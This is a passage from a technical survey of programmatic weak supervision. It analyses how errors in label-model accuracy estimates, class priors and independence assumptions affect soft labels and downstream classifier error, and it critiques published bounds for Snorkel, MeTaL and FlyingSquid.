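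With more checked answers, they return to log-odds weights. Their guarantee then requires the error in every weight to be smaller than the average of $(2a_i-1)\log\frac{a_i}{1-a_i}$ over the sources, which is the average source's expected contribution to the winning margin. This limit is 1.76 if all the sources are 90% accurate, but only 0.08 if all are 60% accurate, which corresponds to an accuracy error of about two percentage points. The limit allows for the worst case, in which all the errors push the vote the same way.

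If errors average out instead, Bai and colleagues can bound the damage. Suppose each true accuracy lies within $\delta_i$ of its estimate $\hat a_i$ and equals it on average. If $A$ is the accuracy that the weighted vote would have if the estimates were exact, the expected loss from not knowing the true values is at most

$$\frac{1-A}{2}\sum_i\frac{\delta_i}{1-\hat a_i}.$$

For estimates of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 and a $\delta$ of 0.05, the bound is 3.75 points. The actual loss is zero, because no accuracies within $\delta$ of the estimates would change a hard label. The assumption that errors average out is weak, because a label model that ignores shared errors overestimates the accuracy of the sources that share them.

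### Confidence thresholds

Some pipelines, such as the one Zhou and colleagues built for database queries, train only on the most confident labels. An error in the soft labels can then change the training set without flipping any hard label. If a pipeline kept only examples with a soft label above 0.85 for either class, it would keep 82% of the examples in the table above using the true accuracies, 34% if the first source's accuracy were estimated at 0.75, and all of them if it were estimated at 0.97.

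Overconfident soft labels are more dangerous than underconfident ones. In *Reliable Programmatic Weak Supervision with Confidence Intervals for Label Probabilities*, Álvarez, Mazuelas and colleagues (2025) give the hypothetical case of a user who treats every label with a probability above 0.9 as correct when only 60% of them are. They propose attaching intervals to the soft labels. Their method considers every assignment of label probabilities that is compatible with the votes and with estimated limits on each source's error rate, then finds the lowest and highest average probability for any chosen group of examples. It does not assume that the sources are independent.

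Both weaker sources disagree with the first on 18% of examples. For these examples, if all three error rates are known exactly, this calculation gives a range of 0.67 to 0.89 around the soft label of 0.8. Every value in that range is above 0.5, so the hard label is the first source's class. If the user knows only that the first source's accuracy is between 0.75 and 0.9, the range widens to 0.25 to 0.89, and the votes no longer determine the hard label.

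### When weighting can beat majority vote

Majority vote ignores source accuracies, so the gap between it and a vote weighted by the true accuracies shows how much estimating them could help. In the 2017 Snorkel paper, Ratner and colleagues define the *modelling advantage* as the share of examples where the weighted vote is right and majority vote is wrong, minus the share where the reverse holds. With the true weights, the example with accuracies 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 has an advantage of 10.8 points. Their definition counts a tied majority vote as wrong, which somewhat overstates the advantage, because breaking ties at random would get half of them right when the classes are balanced.

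They analyse this advantage by *label density*, the average number of votes per example. When votes are sparse, few examples have two votes that disagree, so the two rules seldom differ. Counting the disagreeing pairs shows that, if every source is better than chance, the advantage is at most

$$\bar d^{\,2}\,\bar a(1-\bar a),$$

where $\bar d$ is the density and $\bar a$ the average accuracy. At 0.2 votes per example and an average accuracy of 75%, that is 0.75 points.

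When votes are plentiful, majority vote is nearly always right and there is little left to correct. If each source votes on a share $p$ of the examples, the advantage is at most

$$e^{-2p(\bar a-1/2)^2\bar d}.$$

This bound falls slowly when sources vote rarely. With $p=0.1$ and an average accuracy of 75%, it drops to 5 points only at about 240 votes per example, which would take 2,400 sources. The advantage itself can fall much sooner. When one 90% accurate source and some 60% accurate ones all vote on every example, the advantage is 10.8 points with two weak sources, 9.2 with ten and 0.6 with a hundred.

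The largest gains should therefore come at intermediate densities. Ratner and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation of 1,000 examples, in which they add independent sources that are 75% accurate on average and each vote 10% of the time. They also take random subsets of the rules for their chemical–disease task and find that the advantage grows with the number of rules, so that task was still on the rising part of the curve. Their results for five applications are:

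| Application | Votes per example | Measured advantage (points) | Predicted upper limit (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology | 2.3 | 7.0 | 12.4 |
| Chemical–disease | 1.8 | 4.9 | 7.9 |
| Spouses | 1.4 | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| EHR (health records) | 1.2 | 2.8 | 4.8 |
| Chem | 1.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

EHR and Chem have the same density but very different advantages, so density alone doesn't predict the advantage well. The predicted limit in the last column is based on how the votes split on each example. Snorkel counts the examples in which the outvoted side could still win if its sources were as accurate as possible and the others as inaccurate as possible, and weights each one by the chance that the outvoted side is right. It uses the limit to decide whether to train a label model, and it correctly chose majority vote for Chem.

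By default, the calculation assumes that accuracies lie between 62% and 82%, so a single vote can overturn at most two opposing votes. But a 90% accurate source should be able to overturn up to five 60% accurate sources, so the supposed limit can be too low when source accuracies vary more than the calculation assumes.

When sources conflict, weighting them can improve on majority vote only if they differ enough in accuracy. For three sources with accuracies of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, the correct weighted vote always matches majority vote, however often the sources disagree. Gao, Goswami and colleagues (2022), in *Classifying Unstructured Clinical Notes via Automatic Weak Supervision*, generated large numbers of keyword rules of similar quality and found that a label model did about as well as majority vote. Other benchmarks also contain such datasets.

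### Errors in the class prior

An error in the *class prior*, the assumed frequency of each class, changes the constant term in $S$. Suppose 7% of examples are positive and the only vote is a + from a source with 90% accuracy on both classes. The odds are $(0.07/0.93)\times9=0.68$, so the soft label should be 0.40, but a label model that assumes a prior of one half gives 0.90. The constant it omits is −2.59, which is larger in magnitude than the 2.20 contributed by one such vote. The label model therefore gives the wrong hard label to every example on which positive votes lead by one, even when no sources disagree and the estimated accuracies are correct.

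As long as the accuracies are right, a wrong prior shifts $S$ by the same amount on every example, so it moves the threshold between the classes without changing how the examples rank. Correcting the prior doesn't always make the hard labels more useful. If this one source votes on everything, the correct prior labels every example negative, which is 93% accurate but useless for training. Assuming equal classes gives labels that are 90% accurate and capture nine in ten positives, though 60% of the examples labelled positive are actually negative. Soft labels with the correct prior avoid this choice by assigning a probability of 0.40 to examples with a positive vote and 0.008 to the rest.

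An error in the prior $\theta$ can also distort the accuracy estimates, because the covariances between votes determine only the products $\theta(1-\theta)J_iJ_j$ from the previous section. Suppose three sources like the one above vote on every example, and the label model uses 20% for $\theta$ instead of 7%. It then estimates their accuracy as 56% on positives and 95% on negatives. When the votes are +, + and −, the correct soft label is 0.40. The wrong prior alone would raise it to 0.69, and the wrong prior and wrong accuracies together raise it to 0.93.

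MeTaL takes the class prior as an input. Ratner and colleagues, who developed MeTaL, suggest estimating it from outside knowledge or a small labelled sample. They warn that the share of examples that majority vote labels positive is a biased estimate. With three independent sources that are each 80% accurate on both classes, majority vote would label 16% of examples positive when the true figure is 7%. Ratner and colleagues can also recover the prior from three-way agreement among sources, as Ameur and colleagues do.

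*Firebolt* (Kuang, Arachie and colleagues, 2022) builds three-way agreement into the label model. The user specifies only whether the classes are unbalanced and which is rarer, and Firebolt jointly estimates the class prior and each source's accuracy on each class. On five public datasets, it beat FlyingSquid by up to 5.8 points of AUC, the probability that a random positive example ranks above a random negative one. Changing only the prior doesn't change how the label model ranks examples, so most of that gain probably comes from better accuracy estimates.

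### Sources that vote for only one class

Ratner and colleagues call a source *unipolar* if it can vote for only one class, like the "http" rule in the spam tutorial. They found that unipolar sources were the most common kind among their users. When positives are rare, all the sources may vote only for the positive class. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) explain in *Binary Classification with Positive Labeling Sources* that the negatives can be too varied for anyone to write rules to identify them.

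Two positive-only sources never disagree when both vote, so a label model fit only to those examples would estimate that both are perfectly accurate. The model also needs to account for which examples each source votes on. Kuang and colleagues therefore treat an abstention by a positive-only source as a vote for the negative class and estimate separate accuracies for the two classes.

Suppose 7% of examples are positive, and a rule votes + on 10% of examples, with 30% of those votes correct. It votes on 43% of the positives but only 7.5% of the negatives. A vote therefore multiplies the odds of + by 5.7 and raises the probability from 7% to 30%. An abstention multiplies the odds by 0.62 and lowers the probability to 4.4%. The simple label model assumes that each source votes equally often on both classes, so an abstention doesn't change its estimate.

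The single-accuracy formula also mishandles rules that vote only for a rare positive class. Suppose 7% of examples are positive and a rule's positive votes are right 30% of the time. An accuracy of 0.3 has a weight of −0.85, so the formula counts the rule's vote for + as evidence for −. If two such rules, independent given the class, both vote +, the correct soft label is 0.71, but the formula gives 0.01 even with the right prior. Kuang and colleagues avoid this mistake by calling a positive-only source better than random if its votes are right more often than the class occurs, as they are here. In MeTaL, which also allows a separate accuracy for each class, modelling one-class sources raised the end model's accuracy by an average of 2.8 points across three tasks.

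### Reversed accuracies

A label model usually assumes that its sources are better than chance on average. If they aren't, it can also get the sign of every source's weight wrong. Suppose one source has an accuracy of 0.9 and three have an accuracy of 0.3, all independent and voting on every example, with balanced classes. Their average accuracy is 0.45. The label model estimates an accuracy of 0.1 for the first source and 0.7 for the others, so every soft label $p$ becomes $1-p$. This reduces the share of correct hard labels from 91% to 9%.

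A complete reversal leaves the soft labels as confident as before, so a noise-aware loss does not help. Getting the sign wrong for a single source near chance matters far less, since mistaking an accuracy of 0.45 for 0.55 changes the weight only from −0.2 to 0.2. Ten labelled examples are almost always enough to catch a complete reversal by hand, because they can distinguish labels that are 91% accurate from labels that are 9% accurate.

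## Mathematical bounds from label-model error to classifier error

An error in a soft label can change the end model's expected loss on an example only by a limited amount. Let $p$ be the true probability of + given the votes, and let $q$ now stand for the label model's soft label. Suppose the end model's loss on the example is $\ell_+$ if the true class is + and $\ell_-$ if it is −, with both losses between 0 and 1. The true expected loss is $p\,\ell_+ + (1-p)\,\ell_-$, but the noise-aware loss puts $q$ in place of $p$. The difference between the two is

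$$(p-q)(\ell_+-\ell_-).$$

If the loss is between 0 and 1, its values for the two possible labels differ by at most 1, so changing the soft label from $p$ to $q$ changes the expected loss by at most $|p-q|$. For example, using a soft label of 0.57 when the correct one is 0.80 changes the expected loss by at most 0.23, whatever the end model predicts.

### From one example to the trained classifier

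Let $R(h)$ be the true expected loss of a classifier $h$ over all examples and $R_q(h)$ its expected noise-aware loss. Averaging the inequality over examples shows that these differ by at most $D=E|p-q|$ for every classifier. Let $h^*$ be the best classifier in the end model's class and $\hat h$ the one that training produces. Training is imperfect because the data are finite and the optimiser may stop early, so let $\gamma$ be the amount by which the noise-aware loss of $\hat h$ exceeds the lowest achievable value. Then

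$$R(\hat h)\;\le\; R_q(\hat h)+D\;\le\; R_q(h^*)+\gamma+D\;\le\; R(h^*)+\gamma+2D.$$

The first and last steps apply the inequality, once to each classifier. The middle step holds because no classifier, including $h^*$, has a noise-aware loss more than $\gamma$ below that of $\hat h$. The excess risk is therefore at most the training error plus twice the average error in the soft labels:

$$R(\hat h)-R(h^*)\le \gamma+2E|p-q|.$$

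The proof's only assumption about the features is that the true label is independent of them given the votes. The step from a single example to the average needs this assumption because $p$ depends only on the votes, while the classifier's losses depend on the features. Averaging $p\,\ell_+ + (1-p)\,\ell_-$ gives the true risk only if the assumption holds. Suppose that 80% of examples with a certain pattern of votes are positive, but that 100% are positive among those that contain some word and 60% among the rest. A classifier that uses the word has a different loss on each group, and a probability of 0.8 is wrong for both.

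Without the assumption, the same argument works with $P(+\mid x,\lambda)$, the probability given both features and votes, in place of $p$, but the bound has an extra term, $2E|P(+\mid x,\lambda)-p|$, which does not vanish even if the label model is perfect. If the word appears in half of those examples, the term is 0.4 for that vote pattern. How often real features satisfy the assumption is a separate question, and all but one of the published theorems below adopt it.

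### How loose the inequality is

The factor of 2 cannot be improved in general. Suppose every example has a probability of 0.6 of being positive, but the label model gives each one a soft label of 0.49. A classifier trained to minimise its error rate on these labels always predicts negative, and is wrong 60% of the time instead of 40%. Its excess error is 0.20, close to the bound of 0.22.

Usually, though, the bound is far too high, because it applies the inequality to $\hat h$ and $h^*$ separately. Comparing them directly gives

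$$R(\hat h)-R(h^*)\le\gamma+E\big[(p-q)(\hat\Delta-\Delta^*)\big],$$

where $\hat\Delta$ and $\Delta^*$ are the values of $\ell_+-\ell_-$ for the two classifiers. If the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, each $\Delta$ is −1 where its classifier predicts + and 1 where it predicts −. The two cancel wherever the classifiers agree, so only the examples on which they disagree contribute, and each contributes at most $2|p-q|$. Soft-label errors in opposite directions can also cancel. If half of the examples with the same features have soft labels 0.2 too high and the other half 0.2 too low, the average $|p-q|$ is 0.2 but the classifier loses nothing.

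The three sources with accuracies 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 show how much this matters. Assume that the end model's features reveal the votes, that training is perfect, and that only the first source's accuracy is wrong. In percentage points of error rate:

| Estimate for the first source | Bound from all examples | Bound from disagreements only | Actual increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 13.9 | 0 | 0 |
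| 0.75 | 28.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.65 | 46.5 | 12.5 | 10.8 |

The sharper bound is nearly exact here, but nobody can compute it without knowing where the trained classifier differs from the best one. The published theorems use the cruder bound and loosen it further by replacing the soft-label error with an error in the label model's parameters.

### Four published theorems

The table lists what each theorem adds to the training error. $k$ is the number of classes, $\hat\mu-\mu$ is the error in the label model's parameters, and the other symbols are explained below.

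| Theorem | Added to the training error | Assumptions about the votes | Assumes label independent of features given votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data programming (2016) | $\epsilon/(27\rho)$ | Independent sources, at least 2,000 of them, in a fixed range of accuracy and coverage | Yes |
| MeTaL (2018) | $4k\,\lVert\hat\mu-\mu\rVert$ | The label model's form is correct | Yes |
| FlyingSquid (2020) | $\frac{8k}{e_{\min}}\lVert\hat\mu-\mu\rVert_2+2\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$ | The form may be wrong | No, but a violation increases the KL term |
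| Rühling Cachay and colleagues (2021) | $2\lVert\mu_1-\theta\rVert_1+\lVert\mu_2\rVert_1$ | Either the true model or the fitted one has extra dependencies | Yes |

### Data programming: 2,000 sources

Ratner and colleagues' 2016 paper on data programming considers a linear classifier trained with logistic loss, which is unbounded. For a score $s$, the logistic losses for the two classes differ by $|s|$, so the bound in the core inequality becomes $|p-q|\,|s|$. The proof limits the scores through the regulariser, a penalty of $\rho$ times the squared length of the weight vector. If feature vectors have length at most 1, the best weight vector has length at most $1/(2\rho)$, so $|s|$ is also at most $1/(2\rho)$. The two-sided argument then gives an excess loss of at most $\gamma+E|p-q|/\rho$.

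The theorem replaces $E|p-q|$ with a quantity that depends on the amount of data. It assumes balanced classes and at least 2,000 independent sources, each with an accuracy between 0.8 and 0.9 and a coverage between 0.3 and 0.5. If the number of unlabelled examples is at least

$$\frac{356}{\epsilon^2}\log\frac{m}{3\epsilon}$$

for $m$ sources, the root-mean-square error in the estimated accuracies is at most $\epsilon$ and the excess regularised loss is at most the training error plus $\epsilon/(27\rho)$. With 2,000 sources, an $\epsilon$ of 0.1 takes about 313,000 examples, though it says nothing about the accuracies, since any guess between 0.8 and 0.9 would be that close. An $\epsilon$ of 0.01 takes about 40 million. The added loss is then 0.037 if $\rho$ is 0.01.

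Ratner and colleagues chose 2,000 sources to simplify the statement, but their general version also needs hundreds. Even if every source were 90% accurate and voted on half of the examples, it would require about 400. The proof needs this many sources so that their votes leave little doubt about the class. A small change in the weighted sum of votes changes the posterior $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times as much, which is close to zero when $p$ is near 0 or 1. Even fairly large errors in the estimated accuracies then barely affect the soft labels.

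A label model is hardly necessary in that setting. With 2,000 sources at the bottom of the assumed range, an example receives about 600 votes, of which 80% are right, so majority vote is almost never wrong. The theorem therefore provides little information about the cases in which weighting matters. The paper's applications don't meet the theorem's conditions either, since none has more than 146 sources.

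### MeTaL: fewer sources, a large constant

The MeTaL theorem has no minimum number of sources beyond what it takes to determine the parameters. Ratner and colleagues assume that the label model with the right parameters matches the true distribution of votes and labels exactly, that the label is independent of the features given the votes, and that the loss is at most 1. The excess risk is then at most

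$$\gamma+4k\,\lVert\hat\mu-\mu\rVert.$$

With two classes and a parameter error of 0.1, the second term is 0.8. Since the loss can't exceed 1, the bound guarantees almost nothing. Limiting the added loss to 0.05 would require a parameter error of at most 0.00625.

The proof also drops a factor of 2, as Rühling Cachay, Boecking and Dubrawski (2021) point out in *Dependency Structure Misspecification in Multi-Source Weak Supervision Models*. Its steps give factors of 2 for the two classifiers, $k$ for the classes and 4 for the sensitivity of each posterior probability to the parameters. Their product is $8k$, which makes the term 1.6 in the example. The published constant of $4k$ can still be recovered if the loss is between 0 and 1. The proof adds up the errors in all $k$ class probabilities as if each could raise the loss. But the probabilities sum to 1, so any excess in one class is a shortfall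 in others, and the expected loss can change by at most half the total error.

A more serious problem is the sensitivity of 4. The proof takes this value from a result about log-probabilities and applies it to every pattern of votes, but MeTaL's parameters are probabilities, for which no such limit holds. Suppose a source with an accuracy of 0.999 votes + and five sources, each with an accuracy of 0.76, vote −. The true posterior for + is 0.76. If the label model estimates the first source's accuracy as 0.99, an error of less than one percentage point, the posterior falls to 0.24.

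Such patterns are rare (about one example in 950 here), so an average over examples can still be small. For two classes, independent sources, and a known class prior and coverage, a standard argument gives a valid bound. Let $P$ be the true joint distribution of votes and class, and $Q$ the one with the estimated accuracies. Their total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between them, satisfies

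$$E|p-q|\le 2\,\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)\le 2\sum_i b_i\,|\hat a_i-a_i|,$$

where $b_i$ is the coverage of source $i$. The first step allows one distance for the joint distributions and another, no larger, for the votes alone. The second adds up the distances for the individual sources. Substituting this into the core inequality gives an excess risk of at most

$$\gamma+4\sum_i b_i\,|\hat a_i-a_i|.$$

Each source's error now counts in proportion to its coverage. Misjudging an accuracy by 15 points adds at most 0.60 if the source votes on every example, but at most 0.03 if it votes on 5% of them. The bound is still loose, because in the table above the same 15-point error gave 0.28 when computed directly from the soft labels, and no actual increase in errors.

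### FlyingSquid: a term for misspecification

Both theorems so far assume that the label model has the right form. Fu and colleagues drop that assumption and show that some classifier trained on FlyingSquid's labels has an excess risk of at most

$$\gamma+\frac{8k}{e_{\min}}\lVert\hat\mu-\mu\rVert_2+2\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P(y\mid x)\,\|\,P_\mu(y\mid x)\big)}.$$

The last term measures misspecification by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution of the class given the example and the label model's version of it. The smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of the true label and the votes, $e_{\min}$, is small when a source is very accurate, because its votes then nearly duplicate the label. With two balanced classes and a 90% accurate source that always votes, $e_{\min}$ is at most 0.2, so the coefficient on the parameter error is at least 80. A parameter error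 of 0.1 then adds at least 8 to the bound, although the loss being bounded cannot exceed 1.

The KL term reaches 1 at a divergence of only 0.125, and keeping it below 0.1 requires a divergence below 0.00125. For two classes, combining the core inequality with a standard inequality between KL divergence and total variation gives $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, half of the published term.

This divergence is conditional on the whole example, but the label model uses only the example's votes. The term therefore includes any information about the class that is in the features but not in the votes, as well as any error in the label model. For the sources with accuracies 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, if the features determine the class completely, a label model with exact accuracy estimates still has a divergence of 0.311. This is the uncertainty about the class that remains given the votes, and it makes the published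 term 1.58. A powerful end model, which could benefit most from such features, therefore makes the guarantee worse.

### Omitted and superfluous dependencies

Rühling Cachay and colleagues give a bound that separates two kinds of mistake. They compare a label model of independent sources, with parameters $\theta$, to one that has accuracy parameters $\mu_1$ and additional dependency parameters $\mu_2$. One of the two must match the true distribution, and the user may have fitted the other. If the loss is at most 1 and the label is independent of the features given the votes, the excess risk is at most

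$$\gamma+2\lVert\mu_1-\theta\rVert_1+\lVert\mu_2\rVert_1.$$

$\mu_2$ is the strength of the dependencies that the user left out if the true model has dependencies, or of those that the fitted model wrongly includes if the sources are independent. A single unnecessary dependency with a strength of 0.5 adds 0.5 to the bound even if every accuracy is correct. Both mistakes affect the bound in the same way, though in the paper's experiments, modelling more than a handful of plausible dependencies reduced the classifier's performance.

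The accuracy parameters here are half the log-odds weights, so the term $2\lVert\mu_1-\theta\rVert_1$ is the sum of the errors in the sources' weights. Measuring error in the weights makes the proof sound where MeTaL's was not, because a soft label can change by at most a quarter of the change in the weighted sum. It also makes the bound large. Estimating an accuracy of 0.9 as 0.75 changes the weight from 2.20 to 1.10 and adds 1.10 to the bound, which is more than the maximum loss. Rühling Cachay and colleagues describe their bound as tighter than MeTaL's, but when a source is very accurate, an error can be a hundred or more times larger in log-odds than in probability.

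Their coefficient for the dependencies relies on the assumption that each dependency term is nonzero for only one class. But three of the dependency types they define take opposite signs for the two classes, and so shift the posterior twice as far. One of these is "bolstering", in which two sources that agree provide extra evidence. The published risk bound still holds because its proof, like MeTaL's, adds up the errors of both classes, which overstates the total by a factor of 2.

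The bounds can be compared on the earlier example of three 80% accurate sources, two of which share errors. Suppose that the label model assumes independence and has unlimited data, and that the features reveal the votes and nothing more:

| Quantity | Limit on excess risk |
|---|---|
| Twice the average soft-label error | 0.20 |
| FlyingSquid's KL term | 1.04 |
| Sum of the weight errors (Rühling Cachay and colleagues) | 2.56 |
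| Actual increase in error rate | 0 |

The FlyingSquid row uses the distribution the label model converges to, so its parameter error is zero. In the third row, the dependency term is also zero because this dependence is the same for both classes and cancels from the posterior. The data programming and MeTaL theorems do not apply because the label model's form is wrong. The actual increase is zero because every hard label is still the best available.

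### The $1/\sqrt n$ rate and where it stops

These papers emphasise how fast the bounds shrink more than how large they are. If the label model has the right form, the training error usually falls at the same $1/\sqrt n$ rate as the parameter error, where $n$ is the number of unlabelled examples, so the whole bound does too. Supervised learning has the same rate in the number of labelled examples. Someone who has written the sources can therefore keep improving the guarantee by collecting more unlabelled data.

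The shared rate leaves out the constants, which also affect how much data is needed. Suppose MeTaL's parameter error is 0.1 at 10,000 examples, so that its term in the bound is 0.8. Reducing the term to 0.05 means dividing it by 16, which takes 256 times as much data, or 2.56 million examples. A project with hand labels might reach the same guarantee with far fewer examples.

Misspecification sets a minimum value for the bound. In the example with shared errors, the average soft-label error stays at 0.10 regardless of the number of examples, so twice that error stays at 0.20. FlyingSquid's KL term has the same effect. Fu and colleagues note that a richer label model can lower this minimum because it can represent more distributions, but it may need more data to estimate its extra parameters. With few examples, a simpler model can therefore have a lower bound even if it is misspecified.

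The floor applies to the guarantee but not necessarily to the classifier. In this example, the error rate is as low as possible despite the misspecification.

### Reading an upper bound

An upper bound can show that a label model is good enough. If the average soft-label error is 0.01 and the assumptions hold, errors in the soft labels can add at most two percentage points to the classifier's error rate, regardless of which examples they affect. If that increase is acceptable, the practitioner doesn't need to improve the label model further.

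A classifier can be accurate even when the bound is large. Suppose the true posterior for the likelier class is 0.99 on every example and the label model gives 0.51. The average soft-label error is 0.48 and the bound is 96 points, yet a flexible classifier that minimises its error rate on these labels predicts the likelier class every time. In the earlier case of 0.6 and 0.49, a soft-label error of 0.11 raised the error rate by 20 points. A lower bound on the added error rate must therefore take into account which side of one half the labels fall on, as well as the size of the soft-label error.

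For the same reason, a label model with a smaller bound than another does not necessarily produce a better classifier. The lower bound that Fu and colleagues prove applies only to parameter error, and even unavoidable parameter error may leave every prediction unchanged.

The situation is different if the classifier's probabilities matter as well as its predictions. Suppose an end model flexible enough to fit any function of the features minimises the noise-aware log loss exactly. It then outputs $\bar q(x)$, the average soft label among examples with features $x$. If $\eta(x)$ is the true probability of + for those features, the excess log loss is exactly

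$$E\big[D(\eta(x)\,\|\,\bar q(x))\big]\;\ge\;2E\big[(\eta(x)-\bar q(x))^2\big],$$

where $D$ on the left is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two probabilities. This is a genuine lower bound, and it does not require the label to be independent of the features given the votes. Any soft-label error that survives averaging over examples with the same features makes the classifier's probabilities worse. When the label model estimates the 90% accurate source at 75%, for example, the classifier's error rate stays at 10%, but its log loss rises from 0.311 to 0.379.

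## Independence assumptions and classifiers that beat their labels

The bounds in the previous section limit how much label errors can harm a classifier, but they can't explain why a classifier is often more accurate than the labels it learned from. In the spam tutorial, for example, a classifier trained on labels from an 86.0% accurate label model reached 94.4% accuracy. Whether a classifier outperforms its labels depends on how the sources' errors relate to the features, and papers on weak supervision make different assumptions about this relation.

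### Three independence assumptions

Three of these assumptions are easy to confuse because they all involve conditional independence. Here $x$ stands for the features, $\lambda$ for the votes and $y$ for the true class.

| Assumption | In symbols | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Independent sources | $\lambda_i\perp\lambda_j\mid y$ | Once the class is fixed, one source's vote gives no information about another's |
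| Sufficient votes | $y\perp x\mid\lambda$ | Once the votes are fixed, the features give no further information about the class |
| Feature-blind errors | $\lambda\perp x\mid y$ | Once the class is fixed, the features give no information about how the sources vote |

Label models assume independent sources when they estimate accuracies. *Learning the Structure of Generative Models without Labeled Data* (2017) calls this assumption common, and it doesn't involve the features. Most of the theorems in the previous section assume sufficient votes, which *Shoring Up the Foundations* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2022) describes as the most common assumption in weak supervision. The assumption of feature-blind errors comes from research on learning with noisy labels, where a random process flips labels regardless of the example's features.

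With only one source, independence holds trivially, but the other two assumptions can still fail. For example, the only source might be a rule that labels a comment as spam if it contains "http". Its votes are not sufficient if comments with links are more often spam when they also say "subscribe". Its errors are not feature-blind if the legitimate comments it mislabels tend to share a feature, such as a link to song lyrics.

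Sufficient votes and feature-blind errors are nearly incompatible. If errors are feature-blind, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(+\mid x,\lambda)}{P(-\mid x,\lambda)}=\frac{P(+\mid\lambda)}{P(-\mid\lambda)}\times\frac{P(x\mid+)}{P(x\mid-)}.$$

Unless the votes already determine the class with certainty, they can be sufficient as well only if the last factor equals 1 for every $x$, which means that the features do not help tell the classes apart. A project with useful features and fallible votes therefore violates at least one of the two assumptions.

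### If the votes held all the information

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, object that training a classifier would bring no gain if the votes were sufficient, meaning that the features add no information about the class once the votes are known. Where sources vote, the posterior of a label model with the right parameters would already be the best possible prediction, so no end model could improve on it. Where every source abstains, all examples have the same votes, so the class would be independent of the features among those examples, and no classifier could do better than always guessing the more common class.

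The objection is even stronger for tasks such as text classification, where a careful reader can usually tell the class from the text. If the features determine the class, the class can be independent of the features given the votes only if the votes also determine the class. Each pattern of votes would then occur with only one class, and a label model with the right parameters would make no mistakes.

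An experiment by Lang and colleagues shows that the assumption can be far from true. They label IMDb film reviews as positive or negative according to whether "incredible" or "horrible" occurs more often. This rule votes on only 6% of reviews. If the votes were sufficient, no classifier could exceed about 51% accuracy on the other 94%, because that is the share of the more common class. A linear classifier trained on the rule's labels was right on about 80% of these reviews.

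Ratner and colleagues defend the assumption in one sentence of their 2016 paper, arguing that the sources may depend on the features in any way but together provide enough information to identify the class accurately. This is reasonable for their theorem, where each example receives hundreds of fairly accurate votes and the features add almost no further information. It is much less reasonable for their news application, where only 1.4% of examples had more than one vote.

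A better defence of the assumption is that it makes the noise-aware loss correct. If the votes are sufficient, the average soft label among examples with features $x$ equals $P(+\mid x)$. An end model trained on soft labels therefore learns this probability, even though the label model never saw the features. Such a classifier could not beat the label model, but it could still replace costly sources. The noise-aware loss is also correct under a weaker assumption, that the soft labels are right on average for each value of $x$.

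The simplifying assumption that the votes are sufficient, meaning that the features add no information about the true label once the votes are known, can justify training on soft labels. But a theory that relies on this assumption cannot explain a classifier that is more accurate than the labels it was trained on.

### Errors that ignore the features

With feature-blind errors, a classifier can be much better than its labels. Let $\eta(x)$ be the true probability of + for an example with features $x$. Suppose the merged hard labels are wrong on a share $\rho_+$ of positives and $\rho_-$ of negatives. The probability that such an example has the label + is then

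$$\rho_-+(1-\rho_+-\rho_-)\,\eta(x).$$

If both flip rates equal $\rho$, the probability that $x$ is labeled positive becomes $\rho+(1-2\rho)\eta(x)$. For any $\rho$ below one half, this is above 0.5 exactly when $\eta(x)$ is. The most common label for each kind of example is still the most common true class, so the best classifier is unchanged. For instance, if the features determine the class and 20% of the labels are wrong, a flexible classifier with enough data can still classify every example correctly.

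The noise does make that classifier harder to find. A classifier with true error rate $e$ disagrees with the noisy labels on a fraction $\rho+(1-2\rho)e$ of examples, so the noise shrinks the difference between two classifiers' measured error rates by a factor of $1-2\rho$. Detecting the smaller difference takes roughly $1/(1-2\rho)^2$ times as many examples as with clean labels. This factor is 1.6 when 10% of the labels are wrong, 2.8 at 20%, and 25 at 40%.

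The same calculation applies to label-model errors, because any label computed from feature-blind votes is also feature-blind, even if the weights are wrong. For hard labels, misestimated accuracies can therefore only change the two flip rates. In the earlier example with source accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, badly underestimating the first source's accuracy reduced label accuracy from 90% to 79.2%. Both sets of labels have equal flip rates for the two classes, so with feature-blind errors this drop would leave the best classifier unchanged and raise the amount of data needed by a factor of about 1.9.

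### Unequal flip rates

Flip rates often differ between classes, for example when rules miss many positives but rarely mistake a negative for one. If the labels are wrong for 40% of positives and 10% of negatives, a point $x$ whose true probability of being positive is $\eta(x)$ gets the label + with probability $0.1+0.5\,\eta(x)$. This exceeds one half only when $\eta(x)$ is above 0.8, so a classifier trained on these labels uses 0.8 as its threshold for predicting + instead of 0.5.

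To see the effect on performance, suppose there are 1,000 examples, of which 100 have a true probability of 0.9 of being positive, 200 have 0.7 and 700 have 0.05. In total, 265 are positive.

| Predicts + where true probability exceeds | Predicted positives | Correct among them | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 300 | 230 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 89.5% |
| 0.8 | 100 | 90 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 81.5% |

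The labels have an F1 of 0.64, so the classifier with the shifted threshold is worse than its training labels. Because $0.1+0.5\,\eta(x)$ increases with $\eta(x)$, the classifier still ranks examples as well as one trained on true labels, and its AUC is unaffected. Someone who knows the flip rates can restore the right decisions by predicting + whenever the classifier's output exceeds 0.35, which corresponds to a true probability of 0.5. Without the flip rates, one can choose the cut-off using a small hand-labelled sample.

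Soft labels do not solve the problem in this example, even if the label model is exactly right. If the noisy labels are the votes of a single source, the correct posterior is 0.68 given a vote for + and 0.14 given a vote for −. An end model trained on these soft labels outputs about 0.44 for examples with a true probability of 0.9 and less for all others, so with a cut-off of 0.5 it never predicts +.

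This happens because the label model gives every example with a positive vote the same soft label, 0.68, whatever its features. For one of the 100 most likely positives, the features and the vote together give odds of $9\times6=54$, a probability of 0.98. The noise-aware loss is designed for sufficient votes. When errors are feature-blind, it pulls the classifier's outputs towards the overall class frequency, which is 26.5% here. If the classes were equally common, the pull would be towards 0.5 and would not change the decisions. The pull preserves the ranking of examples in either case.

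### Errors that follow a feature

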